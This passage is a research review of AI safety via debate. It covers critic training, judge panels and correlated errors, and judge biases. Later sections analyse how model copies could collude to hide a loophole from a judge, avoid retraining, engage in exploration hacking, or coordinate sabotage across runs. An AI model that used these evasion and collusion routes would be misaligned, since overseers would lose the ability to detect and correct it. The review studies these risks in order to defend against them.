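Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than RLAIF, and sometimes worse.

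The difference may come from how long the proposer has to adapt. In training, it can learn over many steps what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit this on every later problem. Best-of-*N* selection handles each question separately, so the proposer cannot learn a trick on one problem and use it on another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to persuade the judge transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next.

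Arcadia Alignment also thinks its proposer may never have faced enough pressure to defeat the fixed critic. A stronger proposer might eventually have found wrong solutions that survived the usual objections, and only then would a better critic have mattered. Sonnet's critiques were also weaker because it could not reason privately before writing. It sometimes listed several faults and withdrew them before finding a real one, which could make the judge less likely to accept the real objection. Kenton and colleagues published few details of their runs with fixed critics, so readers cannot tell whether those critics were too weak.

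### One set of weights or two

None of these studies compared a proposer and critic trained with separate weights to a pair that shared weights. The fixed critics come closest, since their weights stayed the same while the proposer's changed. But they differed from a self-play critic both in having separate weights and in not learning, so their failure is weak evidence about what a separate critic could do if it also learned.

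Kenton and colleagues suggest that when the two roles share weights, what the model learns as critic may interfere with what it learns as proposer. A critic has reason to distrust every step, while a proposer has to commit to an answer. Learning one role could also help with the other. For example, a model that practises finding missing cases in the proofs it criticises may be more likely to cover those cases in its own. The accuracy figures cannot separate these effects. One practical reason to share weights is that separate weights would need twice the memory.

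Two copies of a model that are trained separately could develop different skills, but they would probably still have nearly the same factual knowledge. Testing Young's argument would require critics trained on different data, while a test for interference would need to start both arms from the same model.

### Varied opponents

Developers can also vary the critic instead of replacing it. They could use a pool of its earlier versions, which Irving and colleagues suggested as a way to prevent cycles between honesty and lying, or a league like those in game-playing AI, in which several agents learn by playing one another. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching proposers and critics from different points in training. Both roles improved early on, then levelled off, with no clear cycling. But most matches were between opponents from neighbouring points, which would make a slow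 cycle harder to see.

A pool of old critics might not have helped in their experiment. The early critics often conceded, so a late proposer that was paired with one could have earned a high reward for a wrong answer. A pool would be more useful if it kept critics that looked for different faults. For example, one might check the arithmetic and another might test extreme cases.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) varied debating strategies without changing any model weights. It started with 35 short instructions in seven categories, including rational argument, authority, flattery and deception. Copies of a Qwen 2.5 model followed these instructions in debates about stories that the judge could not read. After each tournament, the worse half of the instructions in each category was dropped, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. Because selection happened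 within each category, one successful style could not replace all the others. For comparison, one category kept its worst instructions instead.

After 20 generations, the instructions had an average Elo rating of 544, compared with 412 for the same number of instructions written without selection, leaving out the deliberately bad category. They were also about 24% more varied by a measure of differences in meaning. In one set of runs, ratings correlated with accuracy on new questions at 0.89. But good reasoning was not the only way to persuade. In an example with the smallest model, deception overtook rational argument in the last two generations.

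Strategies selected for winning usually lost less accuracy on new questions than strategies selected in pairs for leading the judge to the truth, by up to 13.9 percentage points. However, some training and test sets had only three questions, and the largest model in the family did not always benefit more than the smallest. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, selecting for truth was slightly better.

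This is weak evidence that varied opponents help, because both reward schemes kept the same seven categories. The study did not test persuasion without the categories, so the benefit could have come from selection alone. All the debaters also had the same knowledge, and an instruction to argue from authority may change which facts a model presents but does not give it new ones.

### What debaters should optimise

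In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn what will persuade the judge, whereas theorists usually assume that debaters already know. The debaters face a series of questions, learn about the judge only from its verdicts, and are never told the true answers. The paper counts the wrong answers the proposer gives along the way.

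It concludes that each debater should minimise its *regret* rather than its losses. The critic's regret is the number of debates it lost but could have won, which excludes those where the proposer gave the right answer with an argument that no reply could defeat. The proposer's regret is the number of debates it lost, because a proposer that knew how the judge decides could have won them all.

The proposer's mistakes can never outnumber the sum of its own regret and the critic's. If the proposer gives a wrong answer and loses, its regret rises by one. If it gives a wrong answer and wins, the critic's regret rises by one, because the critic could have won that debate.

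A small example shows what goes wrong when the critic considers only its losses. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every time, and the true answer is yes. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and the critic replies yes or no. One argument is decisive and makes the judge say yes whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge repeats the critic's reply.

In the worst case for the critic, the proposer gives the right answer with the decisive argument every time, and the critic always loses. Judged by this worst case, all critic strategies are equally good, even always agreeing with the proposer. But if the proposer starts with "no" and the weak argument, a critic that always agrees lets it win, so the proposer has no reason to change. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so over 100 debates it makes at least 25 mistakes on average. A critic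 that always disagrees has no regret, and against it the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right answer and the decisive argument.

Kenton and colleagues' reward of 1 − *r* is also low for the critic when the proposer is right, however well the critic argues. But they sample several critiques of the same solution, so training can still favour the most effective one. The theorem concerns what debaters can guarantee in the worst case and does not imply that this reward will fail in practice.

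Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which opposed debaters can give wrong answers half the time even when they minimise their worst-case regret, while cooperating debaters, which both aim to find the truth, make at most one mistake. The result supports training critics to help, as in Elasky and colleagues' collaborative reviews. It does not show how to give two language models the goal of finding the truth when the only available reward comes from a judge that they could learn to deceive together.

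Errors by the judge can also do disproportionate damage. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* false ones, the number of mistakes can stay close to *k* when *k* is large. The proof concerns debaters that are trying to learn the truth, whereas the critics that invented quotations for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge were rewarded for causing wrong verdicts.

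## Groups of different models as discussants and as judges

If one judge's wrong verdicts can do so much damage, developers may prefer a group's verdict. Researchers can also test model diversity more directly with groups than with debates, because they can replace some members while keeping the task and group size the same. They have done this with models that discuss a question before voting, and with panels of judges.

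### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

In a typical group discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the most common final answer wins. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but no model has to defend an assigned side, and no separate judge gives a verdict. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared discussions among five copies of a small model with a simple vote over the five copies' first answers. These are the average scores on seven tests:

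| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer discussions usually lowered scores. When every Qwen copy read all the others' answers, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Voting beat discussion with Qwen only because of an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round discussion 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. With Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead without the arithmetic test.

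Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a *martingale*, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In their model, each copy gives every possible answer a weight and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Whenever it reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

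Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads all five answers, including its own. If four are right, its belief rises to 7/10, and if only two are right, it falls to 5/10. Each answer has a 60% chance of being right, so the average belief after reading them is still 60%.

A vote over the five first answers would be right about 68% of the time, because independent errors partly cancel out. By the same model, a vote after one round of discussion would be right about 67% of the time. After the discussion, all five copies have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together, and the vote corrects fewer errors.

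Real models can also check each other's reasoning. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting each copy put extra weight on the answer that its own checking supports. A copy's belief in the right answer tends to rise if its checking favours that answer more strongly than its current belief does. In the example, suppose that in each round checking adds a weight of 1, and its chance of favouring the right answer is 20 percentage points higher than the copy's current belief in that answer. The average belief then rises by 1.8 points in the first round, 1.2 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The increases shrink because each round's evidence is a smaller part of everything the copy has read.

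Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the copies' answers also become more alike each round because the copies read more and more of the same text. This could explain why discussion often helps for a round or two and then makes the group's answers worse. To improve checking, they show a model two of its own solutions, which often conflict, and reward it for a correct final answer. This method requires an answer key, and the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for don't have one.

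The martingale result applies to agents that only count each other's answers. A judge that trusts its critic without checking its claims, as the gpt-oss judge often did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, gains little more than an extra vote. But the result does not cover a judge that does check them, so it is not an argument against judged debate between copies of the same model.

### Mixed groups at the same cost

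Using different models breaks one assumption of the martingale result, that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and another gives it 40%. If both start with a total weight of 5 and read both answers, the first model's belief falls to 74% on average and the second's rises to 46%. Their average remains 60%. Under this rule, discussion makes the weaker model more accurate and the stronger one less accurate, unless they also check each other's reasoning or the stronger one is harder to sway.

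*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared varied and uniform groups of models that used the same number of model calls. In each group, three models solved mathematics problems, and three critics then read the solutions and gave their own answers. In the varied group, each solver had trained on a different set of 7,500 problems, and so had each critic. In the uniform group, all three solvers shared one set of weights, and all three critics shared another. The critics scored an average of 41.9% in the varied group and 41.3% in the uniform group, a difference that could be due to chance.

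This experiment tests only a small amount of diversity, because all the models came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. They had slightly different weights and final training data but probably nearly the same knowledge. Models trained separately from the start might differ enough to affect the results.

When Pulici and colleagues used copies of the base model without their extra training, accuracy rose from 36.1% for a copy alone to 39.9% for copies that had read three solutions. This also complicates the martingale explanation, because the simple model predicts no change. The copies may have found mistakes in the solutions, or they may have picked the most common answer, in which case each would be about as accurate as a vote. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with voting using the same amount of computation.

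In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), groups of three small models discussed whether a solution to a problem was correct. The best group of copies of one model was right 87.0% of the time, 0.8 points less than that model alone. The best mixed group was right 84.5% of the time, 3.3 points less than its strongest member. The weaker models may have pulled the stronger one towards their mistakes. But the groups contained models of different ability, so the gap between the groups does not measure the effect of diversity alone.

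Laddha and colleagues suggest that discussion failed because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives models little to examine, so a confident but wrong verdict can spread through the group. The models were also cooperating and were not rewarded for finding a flaw that the others had missed, as they would be in a zero-sum debate.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Judges on a panel can vote without discussing the case. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If *n* equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average vote varies by chance as much as that of a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

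$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0, five judges are worth five. With a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A panel of judges with correlation *ρ* is equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent judges, however large the panel is. At a correlation of 0.6, replacing two of five judges with less similar models could therefore help more than adding 95 similar ones.

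Repeated votes from one model can be almost perfectly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 judges on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of MiniMax judges. For the smallest Qwen3 judge reported, a single vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. If the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took from their judge were as strongly correlated, they would have added little information beyond a single vote, though they still made the reward less coarse.

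Mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent either. Mixed panels in the same study did worse than equally accurate independent judges would have. All the judges received the same prompt, which may have led them to the same mistakes.

Laddha and colleagues also tested panels that voted without discussion. They had 16 small models judge 64,824 solutions to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Phi-4 was the most accurate, at 89.55%. They then tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best judges. The most accurate panel scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, or about 39 extra correct verdicts. The least accurate panel scored 88.82%, which is 0.73 points less than Phi-4 alone.

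The gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the margin of error, and Laddha and colleagues attribute the result to mistakes that the best judges share. But the panels were not very diverse. The five judges came from only two model families, and two of the three judges in the best panel were versions of Phi-4. Laddha and colleagues chose them for accuracy and suggest that panels chosen for unrelated errors might do better. To choose such a panel, a developer would need a set of answers that somebody had already marked.

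The setting was also easier than supervising a model that outperforms its judges. Each judge saw the reference answer and mainly had to decide whether the solution matched it. No model argued for a wrong solution.

### Panels that read a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 human judgments from five experiments, most of them made after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers later combined individual answers to calculate how groups would have voted. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

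Most of this improvement came from the debates. In the data from which the researchers formed the groups, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Combining their answers with equal votes therefore added only about one percentage point, and weighting them by confidence added about four. Weighting probably helped because judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

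The study also tested panels of three and seven language models. The researchers instructed some judges to begin with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one, and varied which side had a majority of one. The uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while the mixed panels drew their judges from a pool of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often the individual judges on seven-member panels were right.

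| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mixed | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Discussion improved the mixed panels by six points and made the uniform ones almost three points worse. The uniform panels' decline could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant. Three-member panels showed a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction.

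The six-point gain for mixed panels is in the accuracy of individual judges, so it does not contradict the paper's abstract, which says that no method of combining judges significantly improved group accuracy for language models. The gain is measured from the judges' accuracy after the debate, which was three points lower than before it, so the debate and discussion together raised accuracy by only about three points. The study did not test voting by mixed panels, although voting was the method that worked best for people.

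Discussion made judges more likely to adopt the majority's view, whether or not it was right. In uniform panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and an incorrect one in 8.6%. In mixed panels, they abandoned a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and an incorrect one in 27.8%. Requiring consensus was especially harmful in uniform panels of three, where it lowered group accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

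The experiment does not isolate the effect of using different models in a jury. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, with details such as demographic background. In addition, Sonnet 4 was the least accurate of the five models when it judged debates alone with an instructed belief, at 50.8% compared with 52.5% to 60.9% for the others. A panel of seven copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro might therefore also have beaten seven copies of Sonnet 4. To separate ability from diversity, researchers would have to test uniform panels of each model.

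### A bias that every judge shares

Using different models as debaters does not remove a bias in the judge. If a judge overrates long arguments, models from any family can win by writing more. The effect may cancel out if both debaters exploit the bias equally, but a bias towards a particular claim favours one side. For example, a judge might believe that checking the balance always prevents overdrafts. A debater with different training may be better than a copy of its opponent at explaining how a race condition can cause an overdraft despite the check, but the judge may still underrate the explanation.

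People have such biases too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read a debate about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. Both debaters had the same evidence. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or repeating facts from the opening to anchor the reader's judgment.

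These changes moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The manipulated side was sometimes right, so the shift measures persuasion rather than a loss of accuracy. Each of the four techniques seemed to help the side that used it, by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but no individual effect was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out new fallacies. They also kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six language models and had not backfired with any of them, so the average effect is a poor estimate of what an ordinary manipulation would achieve. Techniques that worked on language models also influenced people, which is a reason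 to be cautious about panels that combine the two.

A panel can help if its members have different biases. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 40% of the time when its bias favours the false answer. If three judges vote, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is right this often:

| Judges whose bias favours the false answer | Majority is right |
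|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 35% |

When only one judge on a panel of three has the bias, the other two usually outvote it. When all three have it, the panel does worse than a single biased judge, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong. A larger panel with the same bias would do worse still.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. They also warn that a majority vote preserves errors the jurors share. The results for the panels made up only of Sonnet 4 are consistent with that warning, since increasing the number of judges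 from three to seven brought no significant improvement.

Voudouris and colleagues care most about how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could find, which average accuracy does not show. In the example with three judges, a debater that argued about random questions would rarely find one on which two judges shared a relevant bias. A debater trained to win would learn to look for those questions. The experiments with panels have not tested this, because the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argued for assigned statements and were not trained against the panel. A jury that does well in those conditions may still have a weakness that debaters would learn to exploit if they were trained against it.

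## Whether copies would side with each other against the judge

A debate informs the judge only if the debaters attack each other's weak points. Two copies of one model might have a reason not to, because training can give a model goals its developers did not intend, and every copy shares those goals.

Suppose a bank asks two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, to each write a withdrawal function, and a judge picks the better one. The model has acquired a goal of keeping a way into the bank's systems, so both functions contain the same loophole. The judge can't find the loophole, but could confirm it if someone pointed to the line. If Alice and Bob argue only about speed and readability, the bank ends up using a function with the loophole, whichever copy wins.

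Two copies of a model would not need to arrange to side with each other against the judge, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. Irving and colleagues proposed letting each copy see the other's activations as a way to expose lies, but this would also let each see whether the other meant to keep quiet.

### Payoffs for silence and exposure

Irving and colleagues rely on the zero-sum reward to prevent this. Say that a copy wins if it alone reports the loophole, and that the debate is a draw if both or neither do. Each cell gives Alice's reward and then Bob's:

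| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice exposes** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alice gets one more point by exposing the loophole, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If both stay silent, they get no more than if both expose it, so they gain nothing by agreeing to stay silent. They also can't gain by taking turns to win, because their rewards add up to zero over any number of debates.

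There is some evidence that training works this way, since the critic in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment conceded less often as training went on. However, that model had no known goal that conceding would have served.

Now suppose that keeping the loophole secret is worth 2 to each copy, on a scale where winning a debate is worth 1:

| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
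| **Alice exposes** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob is silent, Alice now does better by staying silent too. But if Bob exposes the loophole, she should expose it as well, so her choice depends on what she expects of him. Let *s* be the probability that Bob stays silent and *g* the value of the shared goal. Alice can expect *gs* − (1 − *s*) from silence and *s* from exposure, so silence is better for her when

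$$s > \frac{1}{g}$$

If the goal is worth 2, she has to be more than 50% sure that Bob will stay quiet for it to keep her quiet too. Copies might be almost certain of each other, in which case any goal worth more than 1 could keep them quiet.

Even a goal worth 0.5 might be enough to keep Alice silent, although the formula then favours exposure however sure she is that Bob will stay silent. If she believes that he will choose whatever she chooses, she may compare only mutual silence (0.5) with mutual exposure (0). Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but a model might follow it anyway. Differences in role, prompt and random sampling would make two debating copies somewhat less predictable to each other.

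Repeated debates make silence easier to sustain. With a goal worth 0.5, Alice gains an extra 0.5 by exposing the loophole today. If Bob remembers this and exposes her in every later debate, she loses 0.5 each time.

Developers could also give the debaters a common interest by accident. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but warned that they could then collude on lies that sound consistent. Elasky and colleagues tested collaborative reviews in which both agents could win. Using the judge's verdict in these reviews to train the agents might carry the same risk. Irving and colleagues also describe a case in which one debater, Alice, hacks the debate software so that both debaters win forever. The other debater, Bob, could win by reporting the attempt, but only if he still cared about winning under the original rules.

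### An argument that nobody tries

If a copy exposes the loophole, it earns a reward of 1 regardless of the goal it shares with the other copy, and training makes exposure more likely. Because Alice and Bob share their weights, an update from Bob's success can also make Alice more likely to expose him next time. This would be an advantage of copies, since two models with separate weights would each have to learn to expose the other.

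But training can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose each copy exposes the loophole with probability *p*. Exposing then earns 1 − *p* on average and staying silent earns −*p*, so exposing is better by exactly one point, however rare it is. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the strength of the push towards exposing is proportional to

$$p(1 - p)$$

This is 0.25 when the copies expose the loophole half the time, about 0.001 when they do so once in a thousand debates, and 0 when they never do. Over 100,000 debates, a copy that exposes the loophole once in a thousand debates would do so about 100 times. A copy that exposes it once in a billion would almost certainly never do so, and training would leave the pact intact.

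If the argument is rare only by chance, developers can sample more arguments or add randomness. This may not help if the model deliberately avoids the argument because it expects training to reinforce that argument. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that it is a possible failure in sufficiently capable language models.

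### The exploration requirement in a safety case

A *safety case* sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a hypothetical research agent at an AI company that might sabotage research by reporting false results. They would have to defend four claims:

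1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

If the copies stayed silent about the loophole, the first claim would be false. Each copy could earn more by speaking up, so they would not be at an equilibrium, even if their rewards had stopped changing long ago. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models are not giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One of the researchers confirmed that the guarantee is meant to deal with collusion between debaters, in a forum discussion of the version posted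 by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The advantage of this guarantee is that developers only need to work out whether the models could have earned more, not what they intend.

Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. They suggest drawing many arguments from a trusted model and keeping the best, which would give a lower limit on how good an argument the debaters should have found. They also suggest training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But her reward would also hold up if Bob had the same reason to protect the loophole and so never attacked it.

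A commenter on UK AISI's post objected that a full guarantee might be almost as hard to achieve as alignment. Suppose both copies know a secret password that the judge could check. Revealing it would win the debate, but random sampling would never find it. To rule out such cases, developers would need a way to make the model reveal anything it knows that a judge could verify. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would make it hard to tell when they had explored enough.

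The guarantee is also of little use if the reward is wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that human judgments contain no large systematic errors and that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning. They expect a model to imitate the human judges during training, and acknowledge that this model might collude with the debaters. If it did, Bob would no longer earn a point for exposing the loophole, so training would not reinforce this behavior even if he tried it often. The researcher who replied on the forum said that the sketch does little to address this problem, but hoped that a much less capable judge would be unable to collude. The risk of collusion may be another reason to avoid judges from the debaters' own model family, like those in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

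The fourth claim depends on the agent's runs not working together. The agent would work in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, send out a research paper, and then be reset. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten in one run is about one in nine million. Over 20 runs, however, the agent would make about 20 errors, enough for sabotage if they served one plan. Resetting the datacentre erases any messages one run leaves for the next, but UK AISI notes that the runs might still coordinate "acausally", without communicating, because they come from the same underlying system. The problem of copies predicting each other therefore arises again after training.

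The sketch permits different debaters but does not require them. Buhl and colleagues imagine starting from one pre-trained model and count both players as parts of a single agent. But they also refer to a "pair of models", and they have in mind prover-estimator debate, which gives the two players different roles. The test in which only Bob gets more training also needs two sets of weights, at least temporarily. The four claims do not rule out debaters from different developers, as long as the pair can reach the required equilibrium.

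### Different models as a safeguard

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that developers can make collusion between AI systems difficult, even if the systems are far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he repeats that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, make repeated decisions that the others can observe, and all know they are in this situation. It is also easier when it can continue despite a few defectors.

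Two debating copies meet most of these conditions. There are only two of them, they are as similar as possible, and they read each other's arguments. The judge's main advantage is that either copy can end the pact by speaking up. Replacing Bob with a separately developed model makes the debaters less similar, but there are still only two, and they still read each other's arguments. Drexler goes further and proposes using many different systems to suggest and criticise answers, with limited communication between them and no memory of earlier questions. Copies of a single model could also adopt some of these safeguards, for example by writing their arguments simultaneously and starting each debate with no record of the last.

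Making Bob a different model from Alice helps in two ways. He may have no interest in the loophole, so he should expose it for the point. Even if he would gain from it, Alice can't predict him by considering what she would do, and they are less likely to recognise the same hints. If she thinks there is a 60% chance he will stay silent, she has reason to stay silent herself only if the goal is worth more than about 1.7. But this protection weakens as the goal becomes more valuable. If the goal is worth 10, a chance just over 10% is enough.

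Two models can also side with each other against the judge when their goals differ. Alice might want access to the bank, while Bob wants to avoid the retraining that would follow if the judge discovered what both models had been hiding, so both gain if the judge learns nothing. Developers could rely on the models' rivalry only if their goals conflicted on the point in question, and developing the models separately does not ensure that.

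Models developed separately are not fully independent either. Developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so different models could acquire similar unintended goals. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. This does not show that the models share goals, but it is a reason to doubt that models are independent just because different companies made them.

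This matters even more for a large group of critics. Suppose each of five critics would keep quiet about the loophole 70% of the time. In the last row of the table, their common training keeps all of them quiet in half of all cases, and in the other half each stays quiet 40% of the time, independently of the others.

| Five critics | All stay silent |
|---|---|
| Copies that always make the same choice | 70% |
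| Fully independent models | 17% |
| Different models with a common influence | 51% |

With the common influence, adding more critics could never bring the figure below 50%.

A separately developed model might be most useful for testing a pair of copies. Developers could train it to attack a fixed Alice, as Buhl and colleagues suggest doing with Bob, and see whether it finds a winning argument that her copy never used. If it does, they would still need to learn whether the copy withheld the argument or missed it. If it doesn't, there may be no such argument, or the separate model may be too weak to find it or have its own reason to withhold it.
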